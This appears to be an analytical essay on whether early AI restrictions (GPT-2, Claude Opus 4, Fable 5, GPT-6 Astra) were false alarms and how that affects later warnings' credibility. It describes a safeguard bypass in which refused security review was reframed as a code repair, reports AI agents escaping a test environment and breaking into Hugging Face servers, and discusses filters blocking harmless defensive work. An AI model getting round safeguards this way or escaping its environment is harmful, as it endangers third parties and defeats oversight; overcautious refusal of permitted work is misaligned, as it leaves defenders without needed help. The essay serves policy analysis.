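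Other results in the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their combined estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the research group behind the trial, concluded with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the effect was not large. Many experts had expected a larger one. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

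The trial's results apply only loosely to the two restrictions. Participants could switch between models, so Opus 4's separate contribution is unknown. ChatGPT agent was not among the listed models, though participants had o3, which had performed about as well in OpenAI's tests. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more and arrives earlier. Computer-only tests can also give a very different impression from laboratory work. *Novice Uplift?*, by thinkingaides, discusses a computer-only test in which novices answered 17% of biology tasks correctly with AI and 5% without it, and points out that 17% is still low.

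The finding on both precautions is therefore inconclusive. Hong and colleagues reached it independently of the two developers, although one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both developers belong. The trial does not support the claim that mid-2025 models made novices far more dangerous, but its estimate is too uncertain to establish that the unfiltered models were safe.

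### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, the company released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stricter safeguards, went to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as a repair. It identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit them. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found.

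*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this became a national security matter. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

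Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required the company to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. American export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

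The order was written as a partial restriction, but in practice it shut down the two models entirely. An official who counted only the loss to foreigners would have underestimated the total loss and accepted weaker evidence than a shutdown should require.

Anthropic objected mainly to the weakness of the evidence. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was narrow, and the flaws it had exposed were minor, already known and ones that other public models could also find. In a longer reprint, IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said it had never expected Fable to resist every bypass. It said it had tried to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect attacks quickly.

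#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious.

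The argument had some force because Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and someone had got past some of them within three days. An official could reasonably suspect that hostile hackers would find worse ways through, and if the potential loss is large enough, even a small probability justifies drastic action. Another official told Axios that rival models were not comparable threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

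Officials may have had other evidence in mind. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, though the firm widely named in news reports denied any such link. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

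The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to act and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked firmly but explained little.

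At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

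#### What outside experts thought

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Fable had done routine defensive work, because people who protect software need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. She thought Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the supposed weakness without making the model worse for defenders.

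Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read the report, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for caution, but she said the company was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes.

About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, and that several other models could do the kind of review in Amazon's report. If Moussouris alone had read the report, the letter did not reflect a hundred independent reviews of it, but the signatories did know from their daily work what other models could do, which was the main point in dispute. They also had an interest in the outcome, because many would lose a useful tool if the controls stayed.

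Some critics accepted that a restriction might be justified but objected to how the government had imposed it, which is a separate question from whether Fable was dangerous. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner said that export limits on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but called for a transparent process with clear rules. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

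#### What Anthropic found, and what the government conceded

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack.

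If this is right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop an attacker who wanted that particular help, because other models offered it. In the earlier formula, $e$, the fraction of the loss that the shutdown prevented, would have been close to zero, so no realistic probability of danger could have justified the shutdown.

The government feared a wider problem than this, however. Anthropic explains that its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's technique falls within that margin. A bypass of this kind could be weak evidence about the defences against dangerous requests. By the end of June, Anthropic had found no universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected people to find more bypasses of varying severity.

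Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This would be valuable independent support, but the public heard about it from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in restoring its models.

According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the restrictions to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not say that the alarm had been false. His statement could mean that officials had learned Fable was harmless all along, or that Anthropic had made it safer. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company agreed to security commitments in exchange.

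Judging by Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's separate reading of the report, the technique that Amazon reported was benign. The findings are inconclusive on the wider suspicions that someone could unlock Mythos's full abilities through Fable, or that Mythos had reached a hostile group.

The suspension lasted about two and a half weeks for the public. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos sooner, on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The loss from the interruption is hard to estimate. Anthropic described Fable as a product for hundreds of millions of people, but those people could still use its older models. The loss was probably greatest for security staff whose work only the strongest models could do, and for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the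 public.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Fable returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a more precise figure than Anthropic's own. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When this happens, Fable passes the request to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

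Before the suspension, some users had reported that they couldn't get Fable to do basic defensive tasks. Anthropic had given the model a much larger safety margin than any earlier release, and according to the experts' letter, the protections were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

Anthropic published no figure for how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, but a hypothetical example shows why the number could be large. Suppose a filter checks a million programming requests, 100 of them from attackers, and blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 harmless ones, so 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. If the filter is made stricter and blocks 2% of harmless requests, it blocks another 9,999 of them and stops at most one more request from an attacker.

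Each interruption does little harm when an older model can do the job. It does more harm when a defender needs the stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker does, because a blocked request may leave the flaw unrepaired. Security filters can therefore cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent, and a count of annoyed users would not measure that harm.

Anthropic found that the technique gave attackers nothing special, yet its new filter now blocks the technique almost every time. The filter helped to end a costly shutdown, so it may have been worthwhile for Anthropic even if it prevents hardly any attacks. Users still face a restriction despite the benign finding, though it is milder than the shutdown.

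### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, at the administration's request (AP, 2026). President Trump had recently signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

The limit on Sol was less disruptive than the suspension of Fable. New customers had to wait, but nobody lost a tool they already depended on. AP's account attributes the delay to the government's request and mentions no test result. With no specific suspicion for later evidence to confirm or refute, the outcome is inconclusive.

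On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules, for hacking ability. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on several days of internal tests and experts' assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then slowed Astra's development, added testing and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra was not yet on sale, so most of the burden fell on OpenAI itself.

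By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and said it met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. With suitable tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step.

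Astra is the only one of the six cases with a confirmed outcome. The finding came from its developer, OpenAI, which had set both the threshold and many of the tests. One reason to believe the finding is that a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to pay for strong safeguards, but the rating is also publicity for the model's power. It confirms that Astra had the ability, but not that anyone would have used it to cause harm during those four weeks.

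OpenAI confirmed the danger but still released the model, because it believed its new protections were strong enough. The August measures had given it time to prepare them. This kind of benefit is easy to overlook when people ask only whether the danger was real. It also depends on the restriction starting before the tests are finished.

### Why the outcomes are hard to classify

If nobody builds a bioweapon with Opus 4, the filter may have stopped someone, or there may have been nobody to stop. In theory, a long period without attacks should lower estimates of the danger, but only very slightly when attacks are rare anyway.

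In the invented case, for example, the company starts with a 5% suspicion that its model is dangerous, and attackers would use one in twenty dangerous models within a year. After a year without an attack, the probability of danger falls only to about 4.8% if the company left the model unrestricted, and to about 4.9% if it imposed a restriction that prevents 40% of attacks. Either way, a year without an attack is far from a finding that the model is benign.

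Researchers have better ways to separate a prevented harm from a false alarm. They can test the model with its restriction switched off, as Hong and colleagues did. They can compare it with models already available, as Anthropic did with Fable, because a restriction on one model prevents little if attackers can easily use another. The developer can also look for signs of real attackers in the requests its filter blocked, although a careful attacker's requests may look like a student's. Lifting the restriction and watching what happens, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives clearer evidence but exposes people to the danger if the suspicion was right.

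Developers also release new models faster than researchers can finish good studies. Participants in the laboratory trial finished on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn that newer tools make fewer mistakes in some of the tasks where their participants struggled, and that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Even if the trial had clearly found Opus 4 harmless, Anthropic would have learned little about the models it was selling by the time the results came out.

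This delay lets both sides keep their opinions. Someone who thought the 2025 precautions unnecessary can point to the trial's result, and a developer can reply that its current models are much stronger. That may be a good reason to restrict the current models, but it does not make the earlier suspicion correct.

The warnings also don't state how likely the danger is. OpenAI's August sentence, "We cannot rule out that Astra is Critical", would still have been true when OpenAI wrote it if September's tests had found Astra well below the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a 1% chance of danger and with a 60% chance, so nobody can check whether a company that uses the phrase often is cautious, accurate or exaggerating.

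A stated probability is easier to check, though only over many cases. If a company gives each of twenty separate models a 5% chance of being dangerous, about one should turn out to be dangerous. If ten do, the company's estimates were probably far too low.

### Checking claims of false alarms

Environmental regulators have been accused of false alarms for much longer than AI companies have. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined such accusations in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. In research with colleagues, they had collected 88 cases from published work and interviews in which someone claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that was not real, and found that only four of the claims were justified.

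One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. American products containing it carried a warning label for more than twenty years, until research showed that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people. The other two were the feared danger of food irradiation to consumers' health and a disease of maize.

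Most of the other 84 cases failed for one of a few reasons. Some of the dangers were real, and for others the evidence was still unsettled. Some cases involved an alarm but no regulation. In others, critics had looked at one kind of harm and ignored the rest, or the complaint was that the regulation had created a new risk while reducing the old one.

The same questions help with AI. GPT-2 counts as a false alarm on most of them, since OpenAI withheld the model and the feared misuse did not appear after its release. The laboratory trial did not show that the 2025 precautions were false alarms, because the evidence is unsettled. People who call the whole Fable suspension a false alarm may be considering only Amazon's technique and leaving out the suspicions about who had access to Mythos. The complaint that the order hurt defenders is about a new risk, and it could be right even if Fable was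 dangerous.

Critics had chosen the 88 cases as examples of false alarms, so four out of 88 is the share of their accusations that held up, not the share of environmental regulations that were mistaken. The review would not include mistaken regulations that nobody had complained about. Hansen and Tickner also favoured precaution, and a reviewer who is reluctant to call evidence settled will find fewer false alarms. Their approach is still useful for AI because it requires critics to name the danger, the measure and the later evidence before calling something a false alarm.

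### The six cases compared

The AI cases come from only two developers, and they are well known partly because people argued about them. Thousands of blocked accounts and minor limits attracted no attention, and the comparison leaves out dangerous systems that nobody restricted. A false-alarm ratio calculated from such a selective sample would be meaningless.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Measure and main cost | Later finding | Outcome and who made the finding |
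|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fluent text that people might misuse | Staged release; researchers waited nine months for the full model | No strong evidence of misuse | Benign; OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below its danger threshold | Filter and tighter security; extra computing and some blocked harmless requests | No significant benefit to novices from a group of models that included Opus 4, but a wide interval | Inconclusive; Hong and colleagues |
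| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | Refusals, flagging and expert review; some blocked harmless requests | The same trial, which did not list this model | Inconclusive; Hong and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon's bypass; reported suspicions about access to Mythos | Order against foreign access that became a full shutdown; about two and a half weeks without Fable, then more blocked harmless requests | Weaker models could do what the bypass allowed; wider suspicions unresolved | Benign for the bypass, by Anthropic with support from Moussouris; inconclusive for the wider danger |
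| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | A government request, with no test result in AP's account | Temporary limit to approved customers; others waited | No specific suspicion to check | Inconclusive; no finding |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Slower development and paused internal work; cost mainly to OpenAI | The model met the Critical threshold | Confirmed; OpenAI |

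## Have early AI restrictions made later AI warnings less credible?

Only one of the six restrictions ended with a confirmed danger. If people learn to discount warnings after benign and inconclusive findings, that effect should have begun to appear by September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. People at Anthropic were already worried about it in February 2026, when the company stopped implying that it would halt its own work whenever it couldn't keep the risks low. The employee who led this change argued that people would mostly see such a halt as crying wolf.

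### The grey zone

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, date from 2023 and originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have specified safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic also hoped that reaching such a level would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky explains why he came to doubt this. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, so he is defending his own decision. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't yet convince most people that it is high. His example is the precaution on Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after introducing it, Anthropic still had no compelling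 evidence that the risk was high.

If a company stopped developing AI in the grey zone while its rivals carried on, it would have little evidence to show them. Karnofsky expects the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. A company that had stopped and fallen behind would therefore be easier to ignore. He accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future situation, depending on the evidence and the politics, but opposes promising it in advance.

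The length of the grey zone probably depends on the kind of danger. Laboratory tests of biological risk are slow, while tests of hacking ability, in which a model attacks simulated networks, can take only hours. OpenAI settled its own doubts about Astra's hacking ability in under four weeks. But Karnofsky's grey zone lasts until other people find the evidence convincing, which can take much longer.

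His prediction is also about a halt that would set a developer back, rather than a minor restriction. A filter that slightly inconveniences customers doesn't give rivals a chance to get ahead, and few people would call a developer deluded for adding one.

### A weak case and a lost reputation

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it admitted that its precautions had persuaded others less than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

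Officials may ignore a warning because its evidence is weak, even if they still find its source credible. Suppose a minister puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The developer, whom she trusts completely, sends her test results that are only 1.2 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Her estimate rises to 5.9%, and she does nothing.

A year later, the developer sends her results on another model. Before reading them, she again thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The results are ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If she still trusts the developer, her estimate rises to about 34%. If earlier warnings have convinced her that the developer exaggerates, she may treat the results as only twice as likely, which raises her estimate to only 9.5%. Lost credibility therefore becomes visible when people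 fail to respond to strong evidence. Anthropic's announcement describes the earlier situation, in which the evidence was weak from the start.

Anthropic gives other reasons for the lack of government action. It says policymakers had shifted their attention towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that its strictest future safeguards might be impossible without government help. A government that cares mainly about growth may ignore even a warning it believes.

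There are signs that the early precautions persuaded some people. Anthropic reports that some other companies introduced filters similar to its own against biological weapons. It also says that its policy helped inform early AI rules, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, and the companies may have acted for their own reasons. Still, one would not expect these developments if the precaution had made Anthropic look foolish.

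Anthropic may have lost more credibility by relaxing its rules than by restricting its model. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and he considers the change a broken promise. Karnofsky had already argued in the post that the policy always allowed revisions, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to stopping. People who feel misled this way have a reason to doubt Anthropic's next warning, even if every earlier one was accurate.

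### The pressure not to find a danger

Karnofsky's other argument supports cheap restrictions more directly. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached the next level of danger would have obliged Anthropic to protect it against state-backed theft. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching this level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

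The people assessing the models knew this. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he expected the pressure to get worse as the models improved.

Suppose the invented company must withdraw any model its testers call "dangerous". A 5% suspicion is too weak to justify that, so the testers have a reason to avoid the word. The company then does nothing, although switching off code execution would have saved it 18 units on average. A rule that links a small suspicion to a small restriction gives testers much less reason to hold back.

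Companies in other industries face a similar pressure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can later help lose them a lawsuit. The paper concludes that companies will tend not to write down dangers unless the law requires it. This gives Karnofsky's argument support from outside Anthropic, but the proposed remedies differ. Casper and colleagues want to make it harder for companies to stay silent, whereas Karnofsky wants to reduce the consequences they face for an honest finding.

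Cheap restrictions may make companies' assessments more honest but less persuasive to outsiders. A company that stops selling its best model gives outsiders a reason to think it is serious, because few companies would give up so much money for show. Adding a filter and continuing to sell the model gives them much less reason. Karnofsky acknowledges that a unilateral pause could be a credible signal of seriousness, even though he expects it to fail at present.

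### Should a failed warning count against the person who gave it?

A single harmless outcome is weak evidence against someone who gave only a 5% chance of danger. Shaming people for such a warning teaches others to stay silent until the danger is undeniable, when a warning is least useful. Scoring many of a person's forecasts together would be fairer.

Scoring is the right approach in principle, but it works slowly for rare dangers. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a company gives each of twenty models a 5% chance of being dangerous, and one of them is:

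$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{19 \times 0.05^2 + 0.95^2}{20} = 0.0475$$

A critic who says 0% every time scores 0.05, almost as good as the company's score, even though he dismissed the only dangerous model. A critic who says 1% every time is even harder to refute, because the twenty results are only about 2.3 times as likely under the company's estimates as under his. Settling who was right would take far more cases, and AI companies don't publish such estimates for their models anyway. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by June, would build a track record faster.

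A proposal is also different from a prediction. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies kept training them, and no global catastrophe followed. That doesn't refute the letter, because someone can support a pause while thinking disaster is unlikely. But it may have made the signatories look alarmist to people who read the letter as a forecast.

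Casper and colleagues add that waiting for strong evidence can prevent it from appearing. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. People can also trust a good safety record too much. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

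They also point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco example is a fair reason to question motives, but in that case the danger was real. Someone who chose only cases like saccharin could make demands for more evidence look wise.

They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind. For the second kind, such as requirements to register models or report incidents, they argue that weak evidence is a reason to act, because the rules produce more evidence and the worst result of a mistake is usually unnecessary paperwork.

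The argument supports an order to test a model and publish the results more strongly than an order to switch off code execution, because the latter would limit what a developer may do. A reporting rule is also unlikely to produce an obvious false alarm, since registering a harmless model doesn't imply that it is dangerous.

### The case that AI warnings are a panic

Some critics think AI warnings never deserved much credibility. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley accept that AI can do real harm and that many people discuss this calmly. They object to exaggerated threats, especially claims about human extinction, which they think crowd out more sensible discussion and push politicians towards rules that stop useful inventions.

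Weiss-Blatt and colleagues base their case largely on incentives. A company that calls its product terrifying also makes it sound powerful. Newspapers gain readers from alarming stories, and an editor at *The Guardian* found that an article on the worst AI could do attracted five times as many readers as one on the best. Charities have also funded work on AI's dangers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that one funder, Open Philanthropy, spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work on the danger of uncontrolled AI.

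Together, these incentives make a strong argument against treating frightening predictions about AI as good evidence of danger, however many people make them. If fear attracts investors, readers and donations, the public would hear such predictions whether or not they were true.

A long list of signatures can overstate how far experts agree. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe interviews with early signatories of the 2023 letter. Most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one disagreed with "almost every line". They had signed because of other concerns, many about problems AI was already causing. The signatures were therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but much weaker evidence that they feared extinction.

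Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers the claim that AI warnings are marketing by pointing to people who had nothing to sell. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. It also notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, long before he ran an AI company. Some people have risked a lot of money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

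This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and researchers can influence one another. The argument about newspapers also still applies, because editors can pick the most alarming of many sincere opinions.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think companies gain from announcing dangers, while Karnofsky felt pressure not to find any. Both can be right, because warnings have different consequences. An executive who tells an interviewer that AI might kill everyone loses nothing and may attract investors, but a test report that stops the company's next model could cost it billions. An alarming interview is therefore easier to dismiss as advertising, and deserves more suspicion, than a statement that commits a company to do something expensive.

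Someone who distrusts AI companies because they profit from fear would doubt even their first warning, before any false alarm. This distrust could easily be mistaken for a cry-wolf effect, because in both cases people hear a warning and don't believe it.

### Why first warnings may come too early

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses his name for a more general pattern, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the concern, but people learn to regard it as silly, so it is hard to raise again when the technology improves.

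The first step has some statistical support. If 100 researchers independently estimate the same danger, with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the danger is growing and each researcher speaks up when their own estimate passes some level, the first to speak will probably be someone who overestimates it. This can happen even if the researchers' average estimate is accurate.

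But *The Lemoine Effect* goes too far in claiming that this happens with all alarms about AI. If a danger grows quickly or nobody is testing for it, the first alarm can come after the harm has begun.

The Lemoine effect makes people stop listening to anyone who raises a subject, whereas the cry-wolf effect discredits only the source of the earlier warnings. A company with an excellent record could therefore be ignored because someone else warned about the same danger too early. If this happens often, being careful with its own warnings would not be enough to keep a company credible.

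The cases in the previous section offer a partial test. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true, but US officials still acted on the warning about Fable 5 within about a day, so they had not learned to ignore warnings about language models. However, the GPT-2 warning was about false news, while the Fable 5 warning was about hacking.

The biological warnings are a closer match because OpenAI took up the same concern two months after Anthropic's precaution, even though nobody had established the danger. This counts against the strong version of the Lemoine effect. But the inconclusive laboratory results came later, and OpenAI might have been less willing to follow Anthropic if it had seen them first.

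### Reactions to the warnings of 2026

If Anthropic's later tests are right, the government's response to Fable 5 was too strong for the evidence. People who had stopped listening to AI warnings would have responded too weakly. The security experts who objected compared Fable with other models, and their argument did not rely on earlier warnings having failed.

Evidence stronger than suspicion came over the summer, when about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But *AI doomsaying*, an opinion article in the Indian business newspaper Mint, treats such stories as publicity that will help AI companies sell their shares. The same article mentions reports that two independent committees were set up to investigate, which would be unusual for a publicity campaign.

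In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, the investor Michael Burry called the idea "self-serving". He argued that a slowdown would protect the largest American companies from Chinese and open-source competitors, and that describing AI as dangerously powerful would impress investors. The article notes that this is an allegation, and that Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years.

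The theory that AI companies issue warnings to help sell shares is hard to test because its supporters fit opposite events into it. The article in Mint attributes the warnings to the companies' plans to go public. When Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of its safety work, Burry took the delay as another way to make the technology look powerful. If both going public and delaying it count as evidence of marketing, it is hard to see how a company could show that its warnings are sincere.

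The September call is only a loose test of Karnofsky's prediction. He expected rivals to take advantage of a company that stopped alone, but Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, and the heads of rival companies backed him. Karnofsky also expected critics to see the company as deluded, whereas Burry thought the companies were being clever.

The closest thing to a direct accusation of crying wolf is *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an October essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Jones writes that technology leaders have raised many alarms that didn't come true and that the public is growing suspicious. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and to Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the company and put the chance of this happening within about ten years at 10%.

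Hubinger's estimate can't have failed within a few weeks. Even ten safe years would barely count against it, because he thinks survival is 90% likely. A safe decade would favour someone who thinks survival is 99.9% likely over Hubinger by only about 1.1 to 1. Jones has a better argument when he complains that Coxon gave little detail about how the disaster would happen, because it is difficult for others to check a probability given without reasons.

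The failed predictions that Jones lists include Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the Metaverse and Musk's forecast of a landing on Mars. None of these was a warning about AI, and most were boasts. If other people also think of "Tech Bros" as one source, a company's warnings may lose credibility because of the industry's exaggerated promises, even if the company never restricts a model unnecessarily.

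People who don't believe in one danger may also support restrictions because of another. Jones wants more attention for everyday harms such as copyright theft. He might support restricting an AI system because of those harms while rejecting every claim about extinction.

### The government's refusal to slow down

President Trump opposed new AI rules and dismissed warnings about a danger to humanity, according to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI*. In the same report, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said there had been too many warnings and that companies could choose their own pace. His complaint sounds like alarm fatigue, but Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so a slowdown could cost it a lot.

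Three months earlier, the same administration had treated a narrow bypass of Fable's safeguards as an emergency. Officials may have lost faith in AI warnings after that episode, but there are simpler explanations. The June order affected two models from one company, while a general slowdown would affect the whole industry and might help China. A slowdown has much larger downsides, so under the threshold rule it needs much stronger evidence, even if officials trust the warner as much as before. Anthropic had also complained in February, before the Fable episode, about the government's reluctance to regulate, so the episode can't have caused that reluctance.

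Some doubts were about who would check the AI companies. OpenAI supported independent audits if the government did not regulate, and said it had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. But Conrad Stosz, a former leader of CAISI, said the companies wanted to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors, according to Báo Quảng Ninh. Someone who believes the danger is real could still object to this arrangement.

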